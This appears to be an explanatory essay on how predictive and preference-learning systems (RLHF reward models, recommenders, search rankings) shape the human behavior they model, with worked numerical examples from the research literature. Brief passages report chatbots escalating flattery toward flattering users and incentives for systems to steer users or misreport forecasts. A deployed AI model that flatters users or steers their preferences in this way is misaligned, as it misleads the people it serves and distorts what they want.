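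The 1.39 is the model's estimate, and parts of the model's form can be tested. If she also picks B over C 80 percent of the time, the utility gaps add up to 2.77 and she should pick A over C 94 percent of the time. If she actually does so 70 percent of the time, no set of utilities fits all three figures. The form also implies that a new option never changes the relative odds of the old ones. A standard counterexample in economics is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If a blue bus that is otherwise identical becomes available, the model predicts that she will drive a third of the time, but she would probably still drive about half the time. X makes a related assumption in its model, which scores each post without reference to the other candidates so that the system can store and reuse the scores.

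### From comparisons to a reward model

Chat assistants instead acquire their model of people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to outputs it predicts people will prefer. They then train the assistant further to produce answers with high scores.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual calculation. The reward model gives each output a score, and the logistic formula above turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first output. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose two answers score 2 and 1, so that the model gives the first a 73 percent chance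 of being preferred. If the rater picks it, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks the other, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the total penalty is lowest.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, one of the methods in the PRISM-X experiment. This method calculates how much more likely the new model is than the original to produce the preferred answer, does the same for the rejected answer, and puts the difference through the same logistic curve. It still relies on the assumption about human choice, although no part of the finished assistant corresponds to that assumption.

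The 80 percent could also come from pooling raters who consistently disagree. If four out of five raters always prefer A and the fifth always prefers B, the reward model learns a gap of 1.39, the same as if each rater chose A 80 percent of the time. We therefore can't tell from the gap whether the raters disagree with each other or each choose inconsistently.

Raters also don't necessarily report their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask them how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmless. These are judgments by a standard, and a rater may personally prefer a different answer. The formula treats such judgments and personal tastes alike.

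### Inferring goals from a course of action

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximize a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain a person's actions. The inverse method usually assumes that the utility of a course of action is the sum of the rewards at each step, and that the person is "noisily rational", meaning that she follows the logit model.

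A household robot watches its owner walk from the front door to the kitchen, which takes six steps straight across the rug or eight steps around it. If each step carries a penalty of 1 for her and she goes around 80 percent of the time, the same arithmetic as before gives crossing the rug an added penalty of 3.39, of which 2 offsets the extra steps and 1.39 accounts for the 80 percent. The robot might sensibly keep off the rug, but she may go around only out of habit, because a table used to stand there.

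Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people err in consistent directions as well as at random. People overweight small probabilities, for example, and react more strongly to losses than to gains. Random errors average out as observations accumulate, but consistent errors do not. If someone drives long distances because she overestimates the chance of a plane crash, a system that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she dislikes flying, and more observations will strengthen that inference. Rewards that add up step by step are also a poor fit for something like keeping a promise, since the value of what a person does today depends on what they said last week.

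They suggest modeling people as making good use of limited time and attention, rather than replacing the formula with a long list of known biases, which would always leave some out. A system built this way could learn from a plan that failed, and could treat a choice made after long thought as better evidence of what someone wants than a snap decision. Behavior would still indicate preference, but less strongly.

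### Models fitted to behavior

Another approach uses no explicit formula. To build Centaur, published in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Given a written description of an experiment, Centaur predicts what a participant will do. Nobody can read its assumptions about people directly, the way one can with the logit formula, because they are encoded in its weights.

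In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) keep part of the model readable. They tell a language model that it is a player with, say, "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", ask it to play an economic game, and adjust the numbers until its choices resemble those of real people. Using three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust), they closely matched human behavior in a dataset of 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles. The profiles also predicted what people did in games not used for fitting. The researchers warn that a good fit doesn't show that the traits are people's real motives, since how the language model gets from a trait to a choice is a black box.

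The warning seems justified, because a language model can choose as people do, but for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 language models choose between standard and premium versions of products such as a chef's knife. Earlier research suggests that people who think of a purchase as a treat care less about price and more about quality. All 12 models picked the premium version more often when a cue made the purchase sound like a treat. But among the models whose sensitivities the researchers could measure, only 26 percent of model-cue combinations showed both lower sensitivity to price and higher sensitivity to quality. A shopper simulated with such a model might therefore match current sales but mispredict the effect of a price rise.

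Developers also use language models as simulated users, which talk to an assistant and judge it in place of people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by rerunning their chatbot experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing each participant. The model received the participant's demographic details, description of their values and account of how an AI system should behave. In one version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

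| | Real participants | Simulated, reading real conversations | Simulated, holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's ranking (1 = identical, 0 = random) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Same favorite as the person (25% by chance) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first-placed chatbot best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last-placed chatbot best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

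The first two figures for real participants compare each person's ranking with their own ratings in the same trial, so they indicate how consistent people are with themselves. Across all participants, the simulated rankings closely reproduced the chatbots' relative popularity, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because they cover only four chatbots, and the simulation was a poor model of any particular person.

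The simulated users also imitated real conversation poorly. They tended to discuss remote work and universal basic income, while only real users brought up abortion or the war in Gaza. They wrote polished paragraphs full of agreement, while real users wrote in fragments and almost never flattered the chatbot. When a real user became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but with a simulated user it tended to become less flattering. A developer who used these simulations to look for escalating flattery between users and chatbots would probably miss it.

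GPT-4o is now an old model, and the instructions were simple. Kirk and colleagues mention newer simulators that learn from records of real behavior and may do better. The danger is greatest where developers also train on the simulations, because an assistant would then learn to please simulated users who, among other odd tendencies, usually prefer whatever they read first.

### What the models take for granted

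These models differ considerably in their mathematics, but they generally share some assumptions about people. They assume that a person's preferences stay fixed at least while they are being measured, that her choices are evidence of what is good for her, and that her preferences are independent of the system, which is supposed to learn them without affecting them. A recommender that retrains every night can follow a person's changing taste, but it treats the change as having a cause outside the system. Researchers have built models that let preferences change, though these are still unusual in practice.

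The assumption that preferences are fixed has some support. In 2023, the participants in the chatbot experiment wrote statements describing how they wanted AI systems to behave. By 2025, the share who used such systems every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent, yet 92 percent agreed that their old statements still reflected their preferences. However, showing people their own words encourages them to agree, and nearly half of the participants edited their statements when given the chance, though most edits were small.

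The inference from what users choose to what is good for them looks weaker. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful one. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. After that, the user moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to the impulsive self, and otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay.

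Suppose, for example, that a user gets ten worthwhile videos out of an average visit, each worth 1.5 to her thoughtful self, and that the time it takes to watch any video is worth 1 elsewhere. If half of all videos hook her impulsive self, she watches one more on average after she has had enough, so her visit lasts 11 videos and leaves her 4 ahead. If the company finds videos that hook her 80 percent of the time, the visit lasts 14 videos and leaves her only 1 ahead. At 90 percent it would last 19 and leave her 4 behind, so her thoughtful self, foreseeing this, stops opening the app, shortly after her time on it has peaked.

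Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from its model of them. They allow that high engagement can be harmless, since a host can safely refill a bowl of salad, but consumption figures alone may not distinguish salad from chips. They stipulate that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones, and their argument depends on this. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is a good evening could reasonably disagree. Both selves have fixed tastes, so the model explains how a platform can serve people badly without changing what they want.

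Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more sweepingly that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, should not target preferences. People work out their preferences from their reasons and values, often while choosing, and some options are so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equal either. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones. An assistant that serves someone's current preferences therefore has no guidance for what to do when those preferences change, and may even have a reason to change them. The researchers accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against quality. For a general assistant, they would replace preferences with the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to negotiate. Such an assistant would help with hard choices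 without pretending to know the best answer, and would leave people room to change their minds.

This account of what goes wrong with preferences is persuasive, but the alternative may not be safer. Someone has to write the standards, and a company that no longer judges its success by its users' choices has more room to substitute its own idea of what is good for them. The proposal would also change the question of performativity, because a standard for good assistance doesn't describe the user, and nothing she does can make it true or false. But if developers still learn the standard from raters' comparisons, they are still using the logit model to describe the raters.

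### Fitting the raters to the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters fit a formula better instead of looking for a better formula. They taught people a simple game in which a van earns points on its way to a destination, showed them pairs of short paths, and asked which was better. Everyone learned the same scoring system, so the experimenters knew what each path was worth and could study how people used the scoring system to choose.

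Two different rules have been used to describe those choices. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the destination earns 50. In three moves, one van drives away from the destination and collects two coins, for a score of −1. Another drives towards the destination, scores −3 and is one move from arriving. The "partial return" rule ranks the first van higher because it counts only the score so far. The "regret" rule ranks the second higher because it measures how far a path falls short of the best possible play. Most RLHF research assumes partial return, although earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that regret describes people's choices better.

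The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three ways. First, they displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling anyone to use it. Second, they taught people to calculate that number and choose by it, with practice and corrections, and then tested them on the same game or a new one about a spaceship. Third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

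| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Teaching the rule, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Teaching the rule, new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Displaying the number gives the clearest result, because that test involved the most people and everyone answered the same question. The number is a prosthesis in Callon's sense, like a price per kilo on a label. But displaying it is impractical, because a developer who already knew the right numbers wouldn't need raters.

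The teaching results are harder to interpret. People taught partial return also answered a new question, "which path has the highest score so far?", which is closer to a test of arithmetic than a request for a preference. The groups were tiny, and the significance tests treat each of the several hundred choices as a separate observation, although only nine or ten people made them. Rewording the question had a modest effect for partial return and almost none for regret. In another version of the game, which involved chance, a question meant to move people towards a different rule moved them significantly towards regret instead.

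Reward models trained on the influenced choices mostly led to better play than those trained on the control group's choices. The group that had learned partial return in the original game was an exception. Its choices fitted the formula much better than the control group's did, but the resulting reward models still did comparatively badly.

This is Barnesian performativity in the model's form. The researchers set out to make people's answers fit the assumption, and to some extent they succeeded. They stress that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is reasonable for a game whose scoring everyone had just learned, but the distinction would be harder to maintain for raters comparing essays or medical advice. If people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, then teaching them how to answer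 may also affect what they prefer. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since most RLHF for chat assistants compares single replies, where the two rules hardly differ.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). In the original game, those who had learned regret averaged 6.3, and those who had learned partial return averaged 4.2. Both groups had followed their rule about equally often, so this difference was not visible in the choices used to build the reward models.

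## Learning from behavior that the model has already changed

In the van game, the experimenters set out to change how people answered and then trained reward models on the changed answers. A deployed system can end up with similar data without anyone intending it. A music service that recommends jazz keeps records of what people play, which depends partly on its recommendations. When the service retrains its model on those records, the model learns from behavior it helped produce.

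Standard machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, which the model does not affect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and works out what happens to the rest of the theory. It defines performative prediction as prediction in which the deployed predictor changes the distribution of the data it predicts.

### A prediction that comes true at 4

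Suppose the music service predicts a single number for all its listeners, θ, which is how many hours of jazz they will choose to play each week. The higher θ is, the more prominently the service features jazz. Without the service, listeners would average 2 hours. Each hour in the prediction adds half an hour to what they play:

average = 2 + 0.5θ

A prediction of 0 means that the service doesn't promote jazz at all, which for simplicity has the same effect as having no service.

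In the general theory, θ is all of a model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those numbers. Here D(θ) is the distribution of weekly jazz hours across listeners. The service's error for each listener is the squared loss, (z − θ)², where z is the number of hours the listener plays. The average is the single prediction with the lowest squared loss across listeners, so every time the service retrains, it sets θ to the average it has just observed.

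It starts at 0 and observes an average of 2. It deploys 2, which raises the average to 3. It deploys 3 and observes 3.5, then 3.75, and so on towards 4. At 4 the average is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and retraining leaves the prediction where it is. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ_stable)

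Here ℓ is the loss and E is the average over people. The condition holds the data fixed at whatever θ_stable produces and requires that no other θ fit those data better.

The prediction is now right on average because using it changed what people play, and they listen to twice as much jazz as they would have without the service. The model's form is still wrong, because ordinary retraining assumes that listening doesn't depend on the prediction, which is as false at 4 as it was at the start. As with the axe viewer's click log, the data don't show whether listeners have come to love jazz or play it because it is at the top of the screen.

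### Whether retraining settles down

Economists debated a version of this problem long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the formal reply to two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections.

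In Simon's case, a pollster publishes a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, and voters react to it. The actual share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 percent or higher than a forecast of 100 percent. So if the actual share varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the share that results from publishing it. A pollster who published that forecast would be right even after voters reacted to it.

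This proves that an accurate public forecast exists, but a forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast may never find it. The main result of Perdomo and colleagues is a condition under which retraining does converge, to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β

ε measures how strongly people respond to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, where the distance between two distributions is the average distance by which one would have to shift people's data to turn one into the other. γ and β describe the loss. γ is the least that the loss curves as θ changes, and β limits how fast its slope can change when θ or the data change. For squared loss both are 2, so the condition is simply that ε is less than 1. In the jazz example ε is 0.5, and the distance from the stable point halves with each retraining, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5.

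The same condition covers people who react against predictions. Suppose a navigation app forecasts a delay of θ minutes on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so that the actual delay is 6 − 0.5θ minutes. Without a forecast, drivers behave as if θ were 0, and the delay is 6 minutes. The app then forecasts 6, which sends so many drivers elsewhere that the delay drops to 3. If the app keeps forecasting the last delay it observed, the next delays are 4.5, 3.75 and about 4.1 minutes, alternating above and below 4 and getting closer to it. A forecast of 4 produces a delay of exactly 4 minutes, so it is accurate even though higher forecasts lead to shorter delays.

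Retraining does not settle when people respond more strongly to predictions. If each predicted hour of jazz added an hour and a half of listening, retraining would raise the prediction from 0 to 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25, and so on until listeners had no time left. If the delay on the bridge were 6 − 1.5θ, with a minimum of zero, a forecast of 6 minutes would lead to no delay. The app would then forecast no delay, which would lead to a 6-minute delay, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. A forecast of 2.4 minutes would come true, but retraining on the latest data would never reach it.

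Perdomo and colleagues prove that their condition can't be relaxed in general. If the response is too strong, or the loss lacks the required shape, retraining never converges in some cases. A company can't tell from one model's data whether it meets the condition, because ε depends on how the data differ between models.

### A biased prediction with a smaller error

A stable model has the lowest error on its own data, but another model might have a still lower error on the data that *it* would produce. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its average loss after deployment:

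PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

θ appears twice because it determines both the prediction and the people on whom the company tests it. The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

In the jazz example, stability and optimality coincide if the spread of listening times never changes. But suppose that promoting jazz also makes listeners more alike, because everyone hears the same featured records, and that the variance of their listening times is 4 − 0.5θ. Squared error is the sum of the variance and the squared bias, where the bias is the gap between the prediction and the average:

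PR(θ) = (4 − 0.5θ) + (2 − 0.5θ)²

| Prediction θ | Average hours | Variance | Squared bias | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 (stable) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (optimal) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the service predicts 5 hours, it overestimates listening time by half an hour on average. Its total error is still smaller than when it predicts 4, because the listeners differ less from one another. The error of 2 at the stable point is already half the error of the best possible prediction for listeners the service had never influenced, whose variance is 4. The service reached this lower error without learning anything more about what distinguishes one listener from another.

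Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in error into learning and steering. Suppose the service currently predicts 4 and considers predicting 5. Learning is the change in error on its existing data, where predicting 5 raises the error from 2 to 3. The company can measure only this part from its records. Steering is the further change that occurs because listeners change after deployment, which lowers the error by 1.25, to 1.75. Ordinary retraining never takes advantage of steering. Even if the service started at 5, it would observe an average of 4.5, lower its prediction to 4.5 and then to 4.25, and gradually return to 4.

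To find the optimum, a company would have to try different models on different people, as in an A/B test, or build a model of how people respond. A system that learns by trial and error could also find it, even if nobody planned to make listeners more alike.

The same incentive affects human forecasters. Economists often pay forecasters by a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which honesty maximizes the expected payment. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that these rules can reward misreporting once a forecast affects the event. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and its chance moves a quarter of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. Under the usual squared-error rule, the forecaster does best by announcing 80 percent, which raises the true chance to 72.5 percent and makes the event easier to predict. If extreme forecasts instead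 pushed the chance back towards even odds, the forecaster would do best by announcing less than the true chance. In Chan's model, fines for detected misreporting reduce the distortion but don't eliminate it. Combining fines with a fixed fee does eliminate it, though Chan isn't sure how to fine an algorithm.

A company can check whether its model is stable more easily than whether it is optimal. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, the company can check stability using only data from the current model, by refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. A company that follows ordinary practice can therefore confirm that its model suits the people it has now, but not that a model with different effects on them would have done worse by the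 company's own measure. This limitation matters less when people respond weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for losses that meet certain conditions, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε.

### When people carry the past with them

The basic theory assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models the company deployed before it. This is reasonable for traffic on a bridge, where yesterday's forecast hardly matters. It is a poor assumption about taste, since someone who has listened to jazz for a year may respond differently to a jazz recommendation than a newcomer would.

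Suppose the example also has memory, so that each month the average moves only halfway from its previous value towards 2 + 0.5θ. Monthly retraining still leads to 4, but more slowly. If the service then stops promoting jazz, the average falls to 3 after one month and 2.5 after two, rather than returning to 2 at once. An analyst who stopped the promotion for only a month would estimate that it adds 1 hour to the average, when it really adds 2.

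Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a company can achieve stability however people respond by keeping many models and choosing one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable if the models come from a learning method with "no regret", which means that over time its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The result extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. Earlier guarantees required people to respond weakly and without sudden jumps. When the response is strong, a single stable model may not exist, and Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one can be computationally hard even when it does.

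An example they take from the 2020 paper applies to the bridge. Suppose drivers avoid the bridge whenever the app puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, and otherwise all take it and cause a jam. No single forecast is stable. A forecast of 0 produces a jam and a forecast of 1 produces a clear road, so an app that retrains on only the latest day alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on every day so far, its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and settle close to one half. About half of the days on record have jams, so no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better.

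Farina and Perdomo see this as explaining why common training methods prevent runaway feedback, and the explanation is convincing. But the forecast of one half is useless to a driver, because on any given day the bridge is certain to be either jammed or clear. Stability here means only that the company has no reason to change its models, not that the predictions are good or leave people better off.

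When a model changes people's behavior, their data also become less useful for learning about people it hasn't affected. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an organization that tries a model on some people and wants to know how well it will work on the rest. The paper derives upper limits on how much worse the model could perform outside the trial group, and these limits rise with the share of the group that responded to the model. In the worst case, the trial group fulfils the predictions while everyone else defies them, so the model fails at full launch despite excellent trial results.

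They illustrate this with German employment records. Job centers often use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training makes the prediction less likely to come true. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3 percent, had changed in at least one recorded characteristic two weeks later. The researchers had no records of actual predictions, so they treated these changes as if a model had caused them. The resulting limit on the extra error was 0.3. The changes contributed 0.29 of this, even though only 3 percent of people had changed, and the size of the sample contributed 0.01. For comparison, a forecaster who gave everyone a 50 percent chance would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale, so a limit of 0.3 is too loose to be of much practical use. The researchers assumed very little about how people respond, and stronger assumptions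 give tighter limits.

They advise organizations to keep using the original model, fitted before it had influenced anyone, to predict the behavior of new people, and to use the later data to estimate how strongly people respond to it. Companies that routinely replace old models with ones trained on the newest data do the opposite.

### Two towns with the same records

Two hypothetical towns use the music service. In one, listeners have always averaged 4 hours of jazz with a variance of 2, and nothing the service does affects them. In the other, they behave as in the example. When the service predicts 4 hours, both towns have the same average, variance and error of 2, and retraining doesn't change the model in either. No measure of accuracy can show whether the service has doubled people's listening or only predicted it. If the service stopped promoting jazz, the average would stay at 4 in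 the first town and fall to 2 in the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them.

In medicine, accuracy can even be a misleading measure of whether a model helps patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a poor forecast, and the resulting deaths make the model look more accurate. The other predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff give those patients extra care that keeps them at home, so the model looks inaccurate even though it helped.

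Comparing people who have the system with similar people who don't, over the same period, does settle the matter. The original theory cannot express this comparison. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the theory defines a distribution of data for every model a company might deploy, but none for when the company deploys nothing. The paper adds this case and calls the resulting difference the deployment effect, which is 2 hours in the jazz example.

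Comparing records from before and after the launch is weaker, because people also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A popular film about a saxophonist could raise jazz listening in both towns. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital's patients growing older. Randomly assigning some people to go without the system accounts for such changes, as long as the trial lasts long enough for old habits to fade and the two groups don't influence each other.

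Finding the direction of the change requires holding the prediction fixed and checking whether people's behavior is closer to it with the system than without it.

| How people respond | Prediction in use | Average without the system | Average with it | Gap between prediction and average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz, 2 + 0.5θ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 → 1 |
| Jazz, 2 + 0.5θ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 → 0 |
| Bridge, 6 − 0.5θ | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 → 3 |
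| Bridge, 6 − 0.5θ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 → 0 |
| Fixed taste | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 → 0 |

The model's estimate is Barnesian performative when the gap shrinks and counterperformative when it grows. The music service's prediction of 2 is exactly right for listeners it has not yet influenced, but using it makes it wrong, even though these listeners respond to predictions by moving in the direction of the promotion. The bridge forecast of 4 comes true because it is used, even though drivers react against it. Whether people tend to follow or resist predictions is therefore not enough to determine whether the gap shrinks or grows, which also depends on the prediction in use. Repeated retraining favors predictions that come true.

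### Performative power

A regulator may care less about what a platform has done to its users than about what it could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behavior that a firm can cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over the N users. z(u) is what user u does under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is what she would do under an alternative f, and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the investigator chooses, such as hours of listening. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which the firm may only be able to approach.)

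Suppose the music service could raise or lower its prediction by 1 hour, and every listener would respond by half an hour in the same direction. Its performative power would be 0.5. If a different change led half of the listeners to play an hour more and the rest to play an hour less, average listening time would stay the same, but the service's power would be at least 1, because the formula averages the size of each person's change, regardless of direction.

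The definition doesn't require knowing how the algorithm works, what the firm wants or which market it competes in. However, it measures the size of an effect, not its direction. It also compares the current algorithm with alternatives, which amounts to the effect of deployment only if switching the system off is one of those alternatives.

A firm with little power over people's behavior gains little by steering them instead of just predicting what they will do. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data and P is the firm's power. In a simple model in which people adapt to win a favorable decision, a monopoly has more power when its service is much better than the alternatives, and the most when it can tailor decisions to each person. Two firms offering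 perfect substitutes can have no power, but this result assumes that people know what each service is worth to them and can switch freely. It may not apply to listeners whose idea of good music the service has already changed.

Nobody can test every algorithm a firm might adopt, but the effect of any one of them is a lower bound on the largest effect the firm could have. Hardt and colleagues suggest studying the effect of an item's position on the screen. When two items have almost the same score, a tiny difference in score decides which goes on top, so a large difference in clicks between them comes mostly from position. Researchers can sometimes find such near ties in existing records, and otherwise they can swap the items themselves.

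### Moving a search result down one place

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this with web search in *An Engine Not a Camera*, which takes its title from MacKenzie's book. In an antitrust case, the European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping comparison service by moving rival services down its results and putting its own in eye-catching boxes. The researchers wanted to know how many clicks such changes redirect, but they had no access to Google's software.

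They built a Chrome extension that rearranged each page of search results before the user saw it. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short to notice. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first and second results, swapping the first and third, or hiding the advertisements and shopping boxes. Someone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The researchers recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited, and they ignored each person's first four days in case knowing about the study affected their behavior. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable.

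Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down to second, a relative drop of 44 percent. When the extension moved it to third, its share fell by 27 percentage points, well over half. On pages with a shopping box, which accounted for 3 percent of clicks, the top result received 66 percent fewer clicks in second place with the boxes and advertisements visible than in first place with them hidden. Position seemed to have a larger effect on Bing than on Google, but the Bing data covered only about 600 searches.

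The change in one result's share of clicks is a lower bound on Google's performative power over which links people follow, so these figures put that power at 0.27 or more for the people in the study. The drop from 43 to 24 percent divides the odds of a click by 2.4, although only the web page's place in the list had changed. A logit model that ignored position would represent this drop as a loss of 0.87 units of utility, about five times the effect of position in the chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues, where people read all four replies before ranking them.

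In every order the researchers tried, the top result got the most clicks on average. They conclude that all of these rankings were close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked pages by average clicks would have had little reason to change the order, even if it had started with the second- or third-best page at the top. The mistaken ranking would have produced clicks that supported it, whereas the faulty option formula in MacKenzie's example would have cost its users money.

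There must be limits to this, because the swaps were only among Google's top three results, which were presumably all reasonable answers. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. Google's order also contained information about relevance, since its original top result drew more clicks in first place than the other two did when they were moved there.

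The researchers recruited acquaintances and other people they approached directly, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone, although the Commission's decision reported a similar-sized effect in Britain for a move of two places. Part of the effect probably comes from trust that Google earned through years of good rankings, and it might shrink if the rankings stayed bad. The design could not detect this because it treats each search as independent of earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable when the swaps are small and random, but it rules out any change that builds up with repetition. Putting the second-best page about repairing a tap at the top may lead someone to click on it, but they still want to repair the tap.

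## Recommender systems and users' tastes

A recommender system has more chances than a search engine to change what people want, and its owners have more trouble finding out whether it has. This is because people often open a music service without knowing what they want to hear, and will probably return the next day, whereas someone looking up how to repair a tap already knows what they want.

### Once round the loop

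A recommender predicts a user's taste, ranks its catalog by that prediction and shows her the top of the ranking. It records what she chooses and adds it to the data for the next prediction.

Suppose a new listener mildly prefers jazz to folk. From a list with equal amounts of each, she plays jazz 60 percent of the time. The service treats this figure as a measure of her taste and makes her next list 60 percent jazz. Because she prefers jazz and the list now has more of it, jazz gets 69 percent of her plays. If the service keeps matching the list to her latest plays, jazz gets 77 percent in the third round, 84 in the fourth and 88 in the fifth, even though her taste hasn't changed.

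Fitted only to her plays in the fifth round, the logit model would give a utility gap of 2.03 in favor of jazz, five times the true gap of 0.41. The company could avoid this mistake by recording what it showed her. Jazz filled 84 percent of the fifth list, so the fact that 88 percent of her plays were jazz implies the same mild preference as in the first round.

### Menu, habit and preference

A real listener might change over five rounds. She may play more jazz because the menu changed, as in the example, because she got into the habit of playing whatever the app opens with, or because her preferences shifted and she now wants jazz more than she did. Two comparisons help to tell these causes apart.

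| What changed | If the service restores its first list | On an unfamiliar service with an even list |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Jazz drops back at once | No more jazz than before |
| Habit | Jazz continues for a while | No more jazz than before |
| Preference | Jazz continues | More jazz than before |

The first comparison isn't enough by itself, because an acquired taste can fade as a habit does. Some cases fall between the categories. If she followed a jazz channel in the second week, its new releases will keep appearing in her feed, so a choice she made once keeps changing the options she sees.

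### Three models of narrowing taste

The best-known theoretical results about this loop differ mainly in what they assume about the user. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never change. Each user knows nearly all of what an item is worth to her, but she favors items near the top of the list. She picks the item with the highest value of

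n^(−0.8) × known utility

where n is the item's place. An item in second place must be 1.74 times as good as the one in first place to win, and an item in tenth place must be 6.3 times as good.

To measure how alike two users had become, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two people who each played ten songs, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then compared each score with what the same users would have scored under an ideal recommender that knew their true tastes, since people with similar tastes should end up with similar songs.

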